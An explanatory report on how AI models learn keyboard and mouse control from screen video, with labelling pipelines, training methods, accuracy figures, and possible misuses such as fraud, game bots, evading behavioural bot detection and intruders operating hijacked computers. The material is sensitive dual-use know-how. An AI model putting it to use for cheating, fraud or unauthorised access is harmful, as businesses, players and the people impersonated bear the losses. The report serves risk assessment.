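# Misuse risks of AI models that learn keyboard and mouse control from screen video

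## What these models do and what could go wrong

Some AI models learn to use a computer from video of the screen. Suppose a recording shows an office worker filling in a delivery form. The cursor moves to an empty box, a name appears letter by letter, the cursor jumps to the next box, and eventually a confirmation page replaces the form. The video has no record of the worker's clicks and keystrokes, so one model infers them from the images. It might infer a click on the first box, the letters of the name, the Tab key, and another click. A second model trains on many recordings paired with these inferred actions, and learns to produce the clicks and keystrokes itself when an empty form is on the screen.

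*Watch and Learn* (2025) describes a model that infers what a person did in an ordinary computer program from two consecutive images of the screen. It outputs the type of action (such as clicking, scrolling or typing), the position on the screen where relevant, and any text the person typed. A model that can fill in a delivery form for an office could also fill in forms under false names, and this report covers misuses of that kind.

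### The two kinds of model

An input event is one key press, key release, mouse movement, click or scroll, together with the time it happened. *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which uses recordings of computer games to help train robots, stores these events in steps of a hundredth of a second. One of its examples is the release of the space bar at 2.00 seconds. A long enough list of these events fully records what someone did with a keyboard and mouse.

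The list is inferred by a labelling model, which researchers call an inverse dynamics model. It compares the screen before and after a moment to work out which input event caused the change. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, the announcement of a model named FDM-1, uses copying and pasting to show why later frames matter. The copy command often leaves no trace on the screen, so a model can identify it only once the pasted text appears. A pseudo-label is an action label that a model has inferred, rather than one recorded from a real keyboard or mouse.

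An acting model, or policy, receives only the past and present screen images and chooses the next input event. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that first combined the two kinds of model on a large scale, the labelling model estimates p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₙ) from the whole recording, where o₁ to oₙ are the images and aₜ is the action at time t. The acting model estimates π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) from only the images up to time t. Its task is much harder because it must predict what a person would want to do next, whereas the labelling model infers the action behind a change that is already visible.

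Acting models of this sort usually learn by behaviour cloning, which means copying the actions people took in recorded examples. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) describes this as ordinary supervised learning. Each example pairs what was on the screen with what the person did, and training raises the probability that the model gives to that action. The labelling model, which presses no keys itself, would contribute to any misuse by turning plentiful plain video into training material for an acting model.

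Most people now use "computer-use agent" to mean a language model that operates a computer by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and typing. Neither kind of model fits that description. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents Under Imperfect Priors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical computer-use agent for phone apps. It receives a goal in words, a screenshot and data about the elements on the screen, then writes out a thought, a short description of its chosen action and a command that the phone can execute. FDM-1 skips this writing and goes straight from video to key presses and mouse movements at 30 frames per second. Standard Intelligence trained it without starting from a language model. In the company's test set-up, 11 milliseconds pass between capturing the screen and delivering an action.

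A fast model can drag, aim and steer, which an agent that stops to write before each click does badly. It would also leave no written reasoning for an overseer to check. However, a model without much language is hard to direct. Yue and colleagues' model can take short text instructions, but they report that it follows only simple ones that resemble those in its training data.

The boundary between screen-video models and language-based agents is not sharp. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) describes a labelling model that recovers clicks, drags, scrolls and typing from tutorial videos, and its developers use the results to train a language-based agent. *SIMA 2* (2025) presents an agent that reasons and converses while it controls three-dimensional virtual worlds by keyboard and mouse. Some findings about language-based agents therefore also apply to screen-video models, but each one has to be checked.

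### Why keyboard and mouse control is so general

Programs normally control other software through a programming interface, a set of commands that the software's maker chooses to offer. The maker can limit those commands, charge for them, or offer none. A model that uses the keyboard and mouse does not need them, because it has the same means of operating a program as a person at a screen.

Baker and colleagues chose Minecraft partly for this reason. Their model played through what they call the native human interface, which included dragging items around in menus with the cursor. They named using websites, editing in Photoshop and booking flights as tasks where a lack of recorded actions had held researchers back. Standard Intelligence describes the outputs of FDM-1 as "expressive enough to model any action taken on a computer". Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameWAM*, show that controlling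 a game with a mouse differs little from controlling an office program. The same mouse movement turns the player's view during play and moves a cursor when a menu is open, and their model predicts at every step which of the two applies.

A model can have full control of the keyboard and mouse and still use them poorly. The first model that Baker and colleagues trained on video made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of Minecraft, against 5.44 for the people they had hired to play. After further training, it progressed to making diamond tools. Four years later, Yue and colleagues claim that their model is highly competent at simple games that do not require complex planning. Some models in this family also lack the general keyboard and mouse interface. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, trained a model on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. It outputs gamepad button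 and stick movements and takes no instructions in language, so as released it could not type a name into a form.

### Legitimate uses

Software testing is perhaps the clearest case. In one demonstration, FDM-1 finds a bug in a mock banking app by reaching as many different states of the program as it can. Standard Intelligence also shows the model making a gear in a 3D design program, and wants it to become a "coworker" in design, finance and engineering. For games, *Pixels to Play* (2025), an earlier paper from the group around Yue, mentions prototypes of AI companions, smarter computer-controlled characters and tools that assist a player. Play-assist tools are close to accessibility aids, because someone who cannot use a mouse quickly, or at all, could leave those movements to a model in a game or any other program.

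Training on desktop recordings can also help models control physical machines. Choi and colleagues trained a model on desktop recordings, nearly all of games, and then trained it further on robot tasks. It succeeded 96.6% of the time on a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, against 84.8% for the same model without the desktop training. With a real robot arm, the success rate rose from 70% to 80%, a difference of three successes over 30 attempts. FDM-1 learned to steer a car around a block in San Francisco after training on less than an hour of driving data.

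### Three kinds of misuse

Conventional bots already do harm in all the ways described below, and people have misused language-based agents too. Nobody has documented such harm from a model trained on screen video, so what follows describes how these models could cause it and what that would take.

Fraudsters could use these models to open accounts under invented names, file false claims or review products that nobody bought. They would gain because one machine can replace many paid workers. Banks, insurers and shops would bear the losses, along with the people whose details are used and the honest customers who then face more checks. A model would have to read pages that were not in its training data, type names and numbers accurately, and pursue one goal over many steps. It might also have to get past behavioural bot detection, software that distinguishes people from programs by how they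 move the mouse, type and navigate. Exact typing looks like a weak point. Standard Intelligence compared acting models trained on inferred labels with ones trained on recorded actions. The models trained on inferred labels were better at mouse control, but their typing improved more slowly, which the company attributes to errors by the labelling model.

Bot activity is automated behaviour where other participants, or the company running the service, expect a person. A player might use a bot to climb the rankings overnight, a seller to collect in-game currency, and a marketer to inflate a video's audience. Other players lose a fair game, the game company loses customers, and advertisers pay for viewers who do not exist. Most of this requires little language ability. The model has to react in real time, keep going for hours and pass for human, which is close to what game-playing models are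 already trained to do. The model of Yue and colleagues runs at 20 actions per second or more on a single high-end consumer graphics card. They tested it in four commercial games, two of which were multiplayer.

Much simpler tools can do part of this job. *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (2026), a study of defences against cheats that work from the game's picture, used a third-party aimbot (a program that aims a player's weapon). The researchers ran it on a private server with consenting participants, who had to delete the software afterwards.

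Control of software without permission covers two different situations. In one, an intruder who has already got into someone's computer uses a model to operate programs where the owner is logged in, such as a mailbox or an accounting package, and takes money or information. In the other, a business automates a program that it may lawfully use but whose terms forbid automation. The business saves on labour or licence fees, while the program's maker loses income and control over how people use it. In both situations, the model must find its way around unfamiliar software and recover when something unexpected appears. It also needs a view of the screen and a way to send input, which it cannot supply itself, so an intruder has to break in by other means. Once connected, a model can work remotely and on many machines at once. Standard Intelligence runs its tests over remote-desktop connections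 and reports that one H100, a data-centre chip, can control 42 small virtual machines at a time.

### Dual use, open weights and marginal risk

A technology has dual use when the same capability serves both legitimate and harmful ends. In the banking demonstration, the model tests a mock app by trying every path through it. If someone pointed it at a real bank without the bank's consent, it would be doing the same thing as an attacker looking for flaws. Human-like play also has dual use. Yue and colleagues asked evaluators to count the moments when the model did not move like a person, because unnatural movement makes it a poor companion, but a cheater would also want a low count.

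Open weights are a model's trained parameters, published so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Developers of models that learn from gameplay commonly publish them. Baker, Magne, Choi and Yue, each with their colleagues, have released theirs, and Guo and colleagues have promised to. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, warns that people with direct access to weights can remove built-in safeguards, and that others may find it difficult to monitor what they do next. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by an AI developer that favours open release, concedes that releasing weights is irreversible. NTIA also lists benefits, including a market less concentrated in a few large companies and the ability to use a model without handing over one's data.

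The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A fraudster with a working form-filling script gains nothing from a model that fills in the same form more slowly. Similarly, Choi and colleagues needed only an ordinary download program to get around YouTube's automated bot detection while collecting gameplay videos for their research. Marginal risk is harder to judge for software that changes often or checks for human-like movement, because scripts fail there.

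### What developers have said about misuse

In 2022 Baker and colleagues anticipated no direct negative effects on society from their Minecraft models. Google's paper on the first SIMA agent, *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), mentions risks from "intentional misuse" in hypothetical future deployments, and expresses confidence that careful selection of training data and a constrained deployment keep the risks small. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot constrain its deployment.

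Later statements about misuse are more specific. *Lumine* (2025) acknowledges that its agent for open-world games could be misused as "game cheats or unauthorized automation tools" and opposes any use that undermines fair play. It also calls automation an inevitable direction and asks for dialogue about governance "instead of merely preventing misuse". Guo and colleagues write that models like theirs "could in principle be adapted to other interactive software", and that anyone deploying them more widely should consider authorization and safety. *Game2Player* (2026) names automated play in "online games whose terms of service forbid bots" as a possible misuse, and notes that its own collection contains only offline single-player games.

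Choi and colleagues accept that their models could have dual-use potential, but argue that their focus on standardized gaming environments, together with openness about method, "helps mitigate misuse risks". This is hard to reconcile with the paper's main result, that skills learned from games carry over to quite different tasks. Neither their ethics statement nor the corresponding notes in *GameWAM* and *Game2Player* mention fraud.

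The paper by Yue and colleagues accompanies open data, code and weights, but it has no ethics, impact or misuse statement in the main text or the appendices. It says the group withheld one set of videos because it does not own the copyright. The FDM-1 announcement does not discuss misuse either. Standard Intelligence's *A Brief Fundraising Update*, which reports $75 million in new investment for a team of six, says that current alignment techniques are insufficient for models that learn as people do. This concern is about what a model might do on its own and does not address how customers might misuse one. SiliconANGLE (2026), a trade publication, reports that the company plans to develop safety guardrails for computer use.

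## How key presses and mouse movements are recovered from video

An acting model learns from recordings that pair the screen with the user's key presses and mouse movements. Few such recordings exist, because a program has to log the inputs while the person works. Plain video of people using computers is plentiful, so researchers turn it into training data. They pay people to use a computer while a program records the screen and the inputs, then train a labelling model on these recordings to infer the inputs from video. They run this model on a much larger collection of plain video. They also discard material that would make poor training data, some of it before labelling and some after.

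The cost and accuracy of recovering key presses and mouse movements from video affect the risk of misuse, because anyone who wants a bot for a particular game or insurer's claim form needs examples of people using it.

### The Minecraft pipeline of 2022

Baker and colleagues hired players through a freelancing site at $20 an hour. The players installed a modified copy of Minecraft that saved the screen image 20 times a second and wrote their key presses and mouse movements to a separate file. At first the researchers asked the players to play as they normally would, and later the researchers also set specific tasks, such as collecting wood. The labelling model trained on 1,962 hours of these recordings.

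That model has about half a billion parameters. It takes in 128 consecutive frames, or 6.4 seconds of play, each shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, and predicts an action for every frame. Its first layer combines each frame with the two before it and the two after it, which the researchers found extremely important. Training lowers −log p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T), a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the action the player took. On recordings not used in training, the model got 90.6% of key presses right. For mouse movement it reached an R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average movement.

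An acting model trained on the same recordings needed about a hundred times as much data to predict actions as well as the labelling model. A small set of expensive recordings is therefore better used to train a labelling model than an acting model.

Searches for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" produced about 270,000 hours of video, much of it unusable because a face or logo covered part of the picture or the player was in a different game mode. Crowdworkers sorted 8,800 still images into suitable and unsuitable ones for a total of $320. A simple classifier trained on those images cut the collection to about 70,000 hours, and the labelling model then inferred the key presses and mouse movements in the remaining video.

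Torabi and colleagues had earlier trained the two kinds of model together, with the acting model gathering new examples by trying things out. If the acting model never reached some part of a game, the labelling model got no examples from it. Baker and colleagues avoided this problem because human players reach most of the relevant situations by themselves.

OpenAI spent about $40,000 on the gameplay used to train its labelling model, and estimated that $2,000 worth, or 100 hours, would have been enough for most of its results. However, the model labels only Minecraft, and it can't label free typing because it covers letter keys only where they double as game controls. OpenAI nevertheless announced the work as "a step towards general computer-using agents", and later projects have tried to extend it to general computer use.

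### Why later frames matter

Choi and colleagues trained one labelling model on 259 hours of play from 20 games. The Minecraft model must label every twentieth of a second, even when the player does nothing. Theirs predicts the next input event and its time, so idle stretches take up no room in its limited working memory.

They also shifted the video relative to the actions. The training objective is

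L = −E [ Σₜ log P_θ( aₜ | o₁, …, o_min(t+τ, T), a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ ) ]

As before, the a's are actions and the o's are screen images. T is the end of the recording, θ is the model's parameters, and E is the average over all recordings. The model predicts each action from the earlier actions and from the images up to τ after the action. The "min" only keeps that range from running past the end of the recording. When τ is zero, the model uses only the past and present, like an acting model.

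The researchers trained the model with five different offsets and tested each version on six games to measure how much the extra images contribute. The mouse columns show the correlation between inferred and true movements, where 1 means they rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Video after the action | Mouse, horizontal | Mouse, vertical | Keyboard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
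| none | 0.11 | 0.05 | 39% |
| 50 ms | 0.80 | 0.73 | 49% |
| 100 ms | 0.80 | 0.78 | 73% |
| 150 ms | 0.89 | 0.82 | 77% |
| 200 ms | 0.89 | 0.84 | 74% |

Without later frames, the model can barely infer which way the player moved the mouse. Adding one frame from 50 milliseconds later fixes most of this problem. Inferring key presses requires about 100 milliseconds of later video, probably because a character takes a moment to start walking or jumping after the press. Accuracy for mouse buttons stayed near 95% however much later video the model received, including none, which suggests that this score is a poor test of whether the model is using the images.

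The keyboard score is strict about timing. Choi and colleagues divide time into 50-millisecond slices and count only those in which a key event occurred or the model reported one. If the model reports a press one slice late, that counts as two errors, a missed press in the correct slice and a false one in the next. The 90.6% for Minecraft comes from a different test and is not directly comparable.

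Accuracy falls in games outside the training data. In the shooter Battlefield 6, the model got 48% of key events right without any examples from the game. (The paper's text gives 63%, but its detailed results show a figure close to that only for a specialist model trained on Battlefield 6.) The model recovered the direction of mouse movements moderately well, with correlations of around 0.6, but misjudged their size by a factor of more than three. After the researchers supplied a short stretch of play with true inputs, the error in size fell to about 7%. In a two-dimensional adventure game, the model got 28% of key events right, compared with 12% for a specialist model trained on that game's small dataset.

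### A cheap source of training data, but not a player

A labelling model cannot run a bot in a live game, even on faster hardware, because it infers a key press from the image that follows, and in live play that image does not exist until somebody has pressed the key. Someone could remove the offset, but the result would be a weak acting model, with inferences that drop to the level in the table's first row. That row shows that the model could no longer tell which action the person chose. It does not prove that the model would play badly, since several actions are often reasonable at a given moment.

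Speed is a second obstacle. The published version of the model, open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B*, takes about six seconds to process one second of video on an H100, according to its page.

The more realistic danger is the training data that a labelling model can produce. Choi and colleagues trained their labelling model on eight H100s in about a day (192 H100-hours, roughly $800) and used it to label 1,055 hours of YouTube gameplay from 20 games. They cut the first minute and last two minutes of each video, which usually contain introductions and farewells, and checked the labels for consistency before accepting them.

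The $800 does not include fourteen people's month of work making the human recordings, or the cost of running the model. At the speed open-world-agents reports, labelling 1,055 hours of video would take about 6,300 H100-hours, or about $26,000 at the same hourly price. The researchers' own set-up may have been faster. Even so, anyone who starts from a published labelling model will probably spend more on processing the video than was spent on training the model.

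### Labelling long recordings: FDM-1

Six seconds of video are enough to explain most actions in Minecraft, but in office work a person may copy a figure from a spreadsheet and paste it into a letter several minutes later. Standard Intelligence built the labelling model behind FDM-1 to handle such gaps, using a method called masked diffusion.

The model receives all the frames of a stretch of video at once, with a blank wherever an action might belong. It predicts what goes in each blank, fills in the most certain predictions, and repeats the process with those answers in place. The company uses 16 rounds. For example, a whole paragraph appearing in a letter within a single frame is strong evidence of a paste command, so the model might fill that in early. An earlier moment, when the same paragraph was highlighted in another window, is ambiguous on its own, but the later paste makes a copy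 command the likely answer.

Standard Intelligence also tried a more conventional objective and found that typos were extremely common with it, probably because letters chosen separately can each be plausible and still not form a word. Filling the blanks in rounds lets later choices depend on earlier ones.

For this model, contractors supplied 40,000 hours of recordings that included the actual inputs, and the company reports using the model to label 11 million hours of video. That is 275 hours of inferred labels for each recorded hour, compared with about 36 in the Minecraft project. The announcement gives no error rate for the labels, only indirect evidence from the mixed results for mouse control and typing mentioned earlier. It is therefore unknown how often the model detects a copy command that left no trace on the screen.

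### Labelling office and web software

Three other projects label ordinary computer use and publish error rates. Two of them report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of reported actions that were real) and recall (the share of real actions that the model found).

| | Examples with true inputs | Images behind each label | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VideoAgentTrek* | 154 hours of people using desktop software | ten-second clips, four images a second | 23 hours of similar recordings | F1 of 0.78 for type and rough time of action |
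| *Watch and Learn* | about 600,000 automated actions on web pages | two consecutive images | 600 similar actions | 91.7% correct, including position and text |
| p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* | Mac screen recordings with input logs | ten images over two seconds | 44 hand-checked clips of office work | F1 of 0.86 |

*VideoAgentTrek* recovers actions from video with two models. The first detects when an action happened and whether it was a click, a drag, a scroll, a key press or typing. The second takes the short clip of that action and predicts the details, such as where the click landed or what the person typed. The F1 score in the table covers only the first model, and a detection counts as correct if its type is right and its time span overlaps the true one at all. Reviewers checked 500 of the second model's results on tutorial videos and accepted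 66%.

*Watch and Learn* trained its labeling model without human recordings. A program opened live web pages, performed actions and logged what changed, which makes examples very easy to produce. But the model's 91.7% accuracy was measured on examples from the same automated browsing. The 53,125 videos it went on to label show people using 69 applications, including programming, design and audio software, on three operating systems, and its accuracy on those could well be lower.

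The model from p(doom) infers the direction of mouse movements almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, but its R² is only 0.66, so the distances are often wrong. It can also confuse the Command and Control keys because it was trained only on data from Macs.

Results are mixed on how accurate labels need to be. *VideoAgentTrek* produced 1.52 million labelled steps, many of them wrong, but training on these steps before a set of clean human examples raised a small language-based agent's success rate on a test of desktop tasks from 9.3% to 15.8%. In *Watch and Learn*, bad labels reduced performance. The study took an agent that completed 18.1% of a set of Windows tasks and trained it further on the same videos, labelled in two ways. *Watch and Learn*'s own labels raised the agent's success rate to 24.0%, while labels from a rival pipeline, TongUI, which had scored 72.3% on the web-page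 test, lowered it to 12.9%.

The order of training may explain the difference. *VideoAgentTrek* ended its training with human examples, which could have corrected errors learned from wrong labels, while the Windows agent had no second stage. If that is right, someone building a form-filling tool from scraped tutorials would need either a good labelling model or a modest set of recordings of real inputs in the target program. They could make those recordings themselves.

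### What is hard to recover

An overall score can hide failure on the keys that matter most. *Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026) shows this with small labelling models for the racing game Trackmania, trained on about 25 minutes of play. The game uses five keys, and players pressed the forward key four times as often as either steering key. A model that always predicted "forward" would get a respectable overall score but recover no steering. The researchers therefore calculated F1 separately for each key and gave all five equal weight.

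Two of their models had the same overall accuracy, 92.9%, but differed on the space bar, which restarts the race and which players use once per attempt. The model that also received an estimate of how each part of the picture moved from frame to frame scored 0.73 on that key, against 0.50 for the model without that estimate. Their final recipe reached 93.8% accuracy and an equal-weight F1 of 0.79 in Trackmania. In the action game Cyberpunk 2077, accuracy was still 91.1%, but the F1 fell to 0.62.

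A model that recovers actions from videos of office software can score well overall while missing most single key presses. *VideoAgentTrek* reports an overall F1 of 0.78, with 0.86 for scrolling, 0.82 for clicks and 0.75 for typing, but only 0.14 for single key presses. The model found 8% of these presses, but they made up just 4% of the test, so they barely affected the overall score. A typed word leaves letters on the screen, whereas Tab or Enter may only slightly change a highlight. People use these keys to move between the fields of a form and submit it. *Watch and Learn* covers six types of action, none of which includes keyboard shortcuts.

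Pillai and colleagues also examined individual mistakes. Some presses had no visible effect, such as braking while the car was in the air. In other cases, two different actions looked alike. For example, a car reversing to the right off a barrier appeared to be driving forward to the left because the game's camera was also moving. In Cyberpunk 2077, the model mistook walking backwards for walking forwards. Effects can also appear late, as when a player picks up an item and uses it much later. More video and some form of memory would help with late effects, but not with presses that never change the picture.

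For the steering keys, Pillai and colleagues' best labelling model scored 0.87, while acting models for the same game typically reach about 0.8 without any later frames. They suspect that the labelling model had partly learned what players usually do instead of detecting what this player did, which would be a problem for the whole approach. The experiment by Choi and colleagues used far more data and suggests otherwise, because later frames nearly doubled keyboard accuracy. Still, a labelling model that relied on players' habits would make its mistakes when a player did something unusual, and those wrong labels would look plausible.

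### Reading inputs from a controller display

Magne and colleagues found a way to recover button presses that have no visible effect in the game. They used videos from players who share their games online and add a small picture of their gamepad, on which each button lights up when pressed. If a player brakes while the car is in mid-air, the car looks the same, but the brake button still lights up.

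The researchers collected 71,000 hours of such video. Their software finds the controller display by comparing 25 frames from each video with about 300 pictures of common controllers, then crops the video to that display. A model then reads which buttons are lit and where the two joysticks point. The researchers trained it on eight million artificial examples, made by pasting controller pictures with random button states onto game footage. In a test on six games with known inputs, it read 96% of button states correctly and reached an R² of 0.84 for the joysticks.

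Most of the filtering came after the labelling. An acting model trained on everything did nothing too often, so the researchers kept only stretches in which the player was pressing or moving something at least half the time. They also covered the on-screen picture of the controller in the remaining 40,000 hours, because an acting model could have learned to copy its actions from the picture, which wouldn't work in a game without one.

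The method works only where players choose to show their inputs, so it provides a lot of data for popular action games but is of little use for a bank's website. Magne and colleagues applied it only to gamepads. The on-screen display can lag slightly behind the player's hands, and the same button can do different things if players have changed their settings.

### What a recording could reveal about a person

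Labelling a video can itself be a misuse. Someone might run a labelling model on a recording of another person's screen, perhaps from a shared meeting or a remote support session, to work out what that person typed or how they move the mouse.

Most typed text is already legible in the video, so recovering it doesn't require a labelling model. Such a model would add the order and approximate timing of the keys, and shortcuts that are visible only through their effects. Passwords are the obvious target, but password boxes normally display dots. The video then shows how many characters the person entered and roughly when, but not which ones. p(doom) warns that its model can miss or invent actions that have no visual evidence, so a password inferred from the dots would be largely a guess.

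The closest available measurements concern text visible on screen, and they don't measure how much an eavesdropper could learn from a stranger's recording. In *VideoAgentTrek*, reviewers accepted 67% of 73 typing results from tutorial videos, based on whether the inferred text would plausibly explain the change on the screen. In *Watch and Learn*, 86% of 100 typing actions were inferred correctly, but a program had done the typing.

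Behavioural bot detection looks for human-like mouse movement, so a good copy of a real customer's style could help an impostor. Software can follow a visible cursor without a labelling model, but it needs one to recover clicks, and to recover mouse movement in games where the mouse turns the view and there is no cursor. Both methods are likely to lose some fine detail. Gameplay projects typically work with 20 images a second and p(doom) with five, so quick corrections between two images disappear. p(doom) also describes its timing and distances as noisy.

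None of the accuracy tests above measures whether the recovered movements or typing rhythm could identify one person among many, or pass for that person's own. They pool everyone's recordings and check whether the labels are good enough for training. A direct test would need recordings from many people, paired with the actual inputs, and would check whether a model could match new recordings to the right person. Inferring personal habits from screen video is a plausible misuse, but its reliability is unknown because no one has measured it for these models.

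Researchers also publish recordings of players' actual inputs, which reveal more than anything a model infers from video. Baker and colleagues gave their players random names such as "grumpy-amethyst-chipmunk" before releasing the data. Choi and colleagues used automated checks and manual review to remove sensitive information. These measures hide the players' identities, but the data must still include the timing of their key presses and the paths of their mouse movements, because the models learn from these.

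## How a model learns to act from labelled video

Once a labelling model has added key presses and mouse movements to a video, an acting model can learn from it much as it would from a recording of real inputs. It learns to predict what the person did next, with no information about what the person wanted or whether they succeeded. Many of the model's potential uses for cheats and fraudsters, and many of its weaknesses, result from this training.

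### Predicting the next action

The training objective for a model with parameters φ is

L(φ) = −E [ Σₜ log π_φ( aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ ) ]

The symbols mean the same as in the labelling model's objective, but the images stop at time t, so the model's input does not show what the action led to.

Suppose the worker filling in the delivery form has just typed a name and presses Tab. If the model gave Tab a probability of 0.5, this step adds −log 0.5, or about 0.69, to the loss, compared with only about 0.11 if it gave Tab 0.9. Training adjusts the parameters to make Tab more probable when the screen and recent actions are similar to these. The procedure is the same with inferred labels, but if the labelling model missed the Tab press, the acting model learns to do nothing after the name is typed.

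When the model runs, it samples an action from its predicted probabilities, a program carries the action out, and the model receives the next screen image. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, needs a score to maximise, which somebody has to design for each game or program. Behaviour cloning needs only recordings, so it can be used for any software that people have recorded themselves using.

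The best-known weakness of this method is that the model learns from screens that people produced but must act on screens produced by its own actions. If it types a postcode into the telephone box, it may face a screen unlike any in its training data, with no example of how to recover. To reduce this problem, Yue and colleagues had a person watch their model play and take over when it got stuck. They trained only on the person's actions in these stretches, which make up less than 1% of their data.

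They also found a less obvious mismatch between training and live play. The training videos were compressed but the live images were not, and different code shrank the images in each case. The images looked identical to the eye, but the model behaved worse in live games than its test scores suggested. Using the same code for both helped, as did randomly changing the colour, blur and angle of the training images. Standard Intelligence has a similar problem with delay. Its model FDM-1 was trained without lag, so the company places its graphics chips and test machines in the same cloud region. An intruder who ran a model like this over a slow connection with a compressed picture might therefore get much worse results than the developers' demonstrations suggest.

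### FDM-1: long memory and no written reasoning

Standard Intelligence designed FDM-1 to handle long stretches of video at once. Models process data in small units called tokens, and the company says a typical vision-language model uses a million of them for one minute of screen video at 30 frames a second. The company's own video encoder, which turns images into tokens, fits an hour and 40 minutes into a million tokens, which is between five and six per frame.

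Screen recordings are hard to compress because a cursor crossing an empty desktop contains almost no information, while a scrolling page of text contains a great deal. An encoder that uses the same amount of space for both either wastes space on the desktop or blurs the text. Standard Intelligence trained its encoder on a prediction task with parts of the data hidden, which needs no labels, and reports that it learned to transcribe text about a hundred times faster than a standard image encoder did. A model that fills in forms has to read the labels on the boxes and remember what it entered several pages earlier, so it needs an encoder that keeps text legible without wasting space.

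The acting model outputs keyboard and mouse events. Each key press, key release and scroll has its own token. Mouse movement is harder to represent because the cursor can travel any number of pixels between two frames. The company splits each movement into a horizontal and a vertical part, scales both to the size of the screen, and sorts each into one of 49 bins. The bins are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones, so the model can make fine corrections near a button but only approximates long movements across the screen. With every mouse movement, the model also predicts where the next click will land, which helps keep the cursor on course.

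FDM-1 writes no reasoning, so it can keep up with continuous actions such as scrolling and shaping a 3D object. It is difficult to direct in words, but this may be temporary. Its training data include about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts, which the company added mainly to prepare the model for later training on instructions.

Standard Intelligence compared models trained on inferred labels with models trained on contractors' recordings, using 5,000 attempts per task at each checkpoint. The models trained on inferred labels were better at controlling the mouse, remembering symbols and manipulating an interface, but they improved more slowly at typing and verbal tasks.

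The company's comparison of the two kinds of label, which it describes as near parity, mixes quality with quantity. The curves for the contractors' data end early because those models had begun to repeat their training examples, while plenty of labelled internet video remained. Most likely, a very large amount of slightly wrong data works better than a smaller amount of correct data for moving and clicking. Correct data still help with typing, where one wrong character can make an account number useless, and Standard Intelligence is considering a mixture of the two.

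The company's tests also give the model an advantage it would not have on a real website. The company can save the complete state of a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and start thousands of attempts from that point. Someone misusing a model on a live bank site could not reset the site after each wrong click.

### Open-P2P: a small model for games

Yue and colleagues' model, Open-P2P, appears to be smaller than FDM-1 and covers only games, but they report its results in much more detail. Experienced players recorded more than 8,300 hours of play in over 40 games, including Doom, Call of Duty, Roblox games and a truck simulator. At 20 images a second, this gives about 600 million image-action pairs. Automatic checks flagged suspicious recordings, such as those with one key held down more than 60% of the time, and people then reviewed them.

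The researchers wanted a model that runs on a player's own computer, so they trained a compact one from scratch instead of adapting a large language model. Their model shrinks each image to 192 by 192 pixels and condenses it into a single token. Its context covers the last 200 steps, or ten seconds.

Each action takes eight tokens: four for keys, two for horizontal and vertical mouse movement, and two for mouse buttons. Treating every combination of keys and movements as a separate option would make the list of options impossibly long. The model therefore splits the probability of an action into eight factors:

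π( aₜ | hₜ ) = π( aₜ¹ | hₜ ) × π( aₜ² | hₜ, aₜ¹ ) × … × π( aₜ⁸ | hₜ, aₜ¹, …, aₜ⁷ )

Here hₜ stands for everything the model has available at time t, and the superscripts number the eight tokens. Each token can depend on the ones before it, so the model can turn the mouse to suit the direction it is walking. The large network runs only once per step and passes a summary to a small network, which produces the eight tokens. This made the model about five times faster than having the large network produce them all.

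Yue and colleagues trained four sizes of model and tested each 16 times in two simple games they had made, a hovercraft race and a shooter. They measured speed on an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card.

| Parameters | Maximum actions per second | Average lap time | Hits scored minus hits taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 80 | 41.1 s | 25.3 |
| 300 million | 64 | 41.7 s | 25.1 |
| 600 million | 62 | 38.1 s | 26.5 |
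| 1.2 billion | 40 | 36.8 s | 26.6 |

All four models produce well over the 20 actions a second that the games require. The largest model has eight times as many parameters as the smallest, but its laps are only about 10% faster. Its lap times also vary less, with a standard deviation of 2.9 seconds against 8.8. In the shooter, the differences are too small to mean much. A cheat would therefore lose little by using the smallest model for simple play.

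More data helped too, at a predictable rate. For the largest model, the researchers fitted the loss on unseen recordings to

L(D) = L_∞ + ( D_c / D )^α

where D is the number of training frames, L_∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and D_c and α are constants. They found α to be about 0.23. Doubling the data therefore removes about 15% of the loss that more data can remove, and ten times as much data removes about 42%.

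Commercial games have no convenient score for comparing the models, so evaluators watched 20 videos per model without knowing which model had made them. They counted collisions with walls, shots into the air, missed targets, idleness, camera shake and behaviour that did not look human, such as running in loops. They generally preferred the larger models. The published counts for Doom and Quake add up to 43 faults in about 15 minutes for the largest model, including nine for behaviour that did not look human, and 63 in about 16 minutes for the smallest, including 16 for such behaviour.

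Yue and colleagues describe their best model as competitive with human players. Their project page shows it in a match against a person, but the evaluators compared the four models only with one another. Most of the clips were also shorter than two minutes and began at chosen points in the game, so they are weak evidence about whether the model could play unattended through the night, as someone farming in-game currency would want.

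Open-P2P can take written instructions. A commercial model that understands video wrote the instructions for the recordings after watching them. Yue and colleagues tested this ability in a Quake maze where the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. They report that the largest model pressed all three in about 20% of trials without an instruction, and in about 80% when told to press the red button. There were only five trials of each kind, so the gap is about three successes.

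The way players pressed the buttons helps explain the failures without an instruction. Many pressed them in passing while turning around, so the decisive action barely stood out from ordinary movement. Training a model to imitate the whole recording gives that moment little extra weight. Ticking a consent box on a claim form is similar, because it is one brief click among hundreds of events, but the form cannot be submitted without it.

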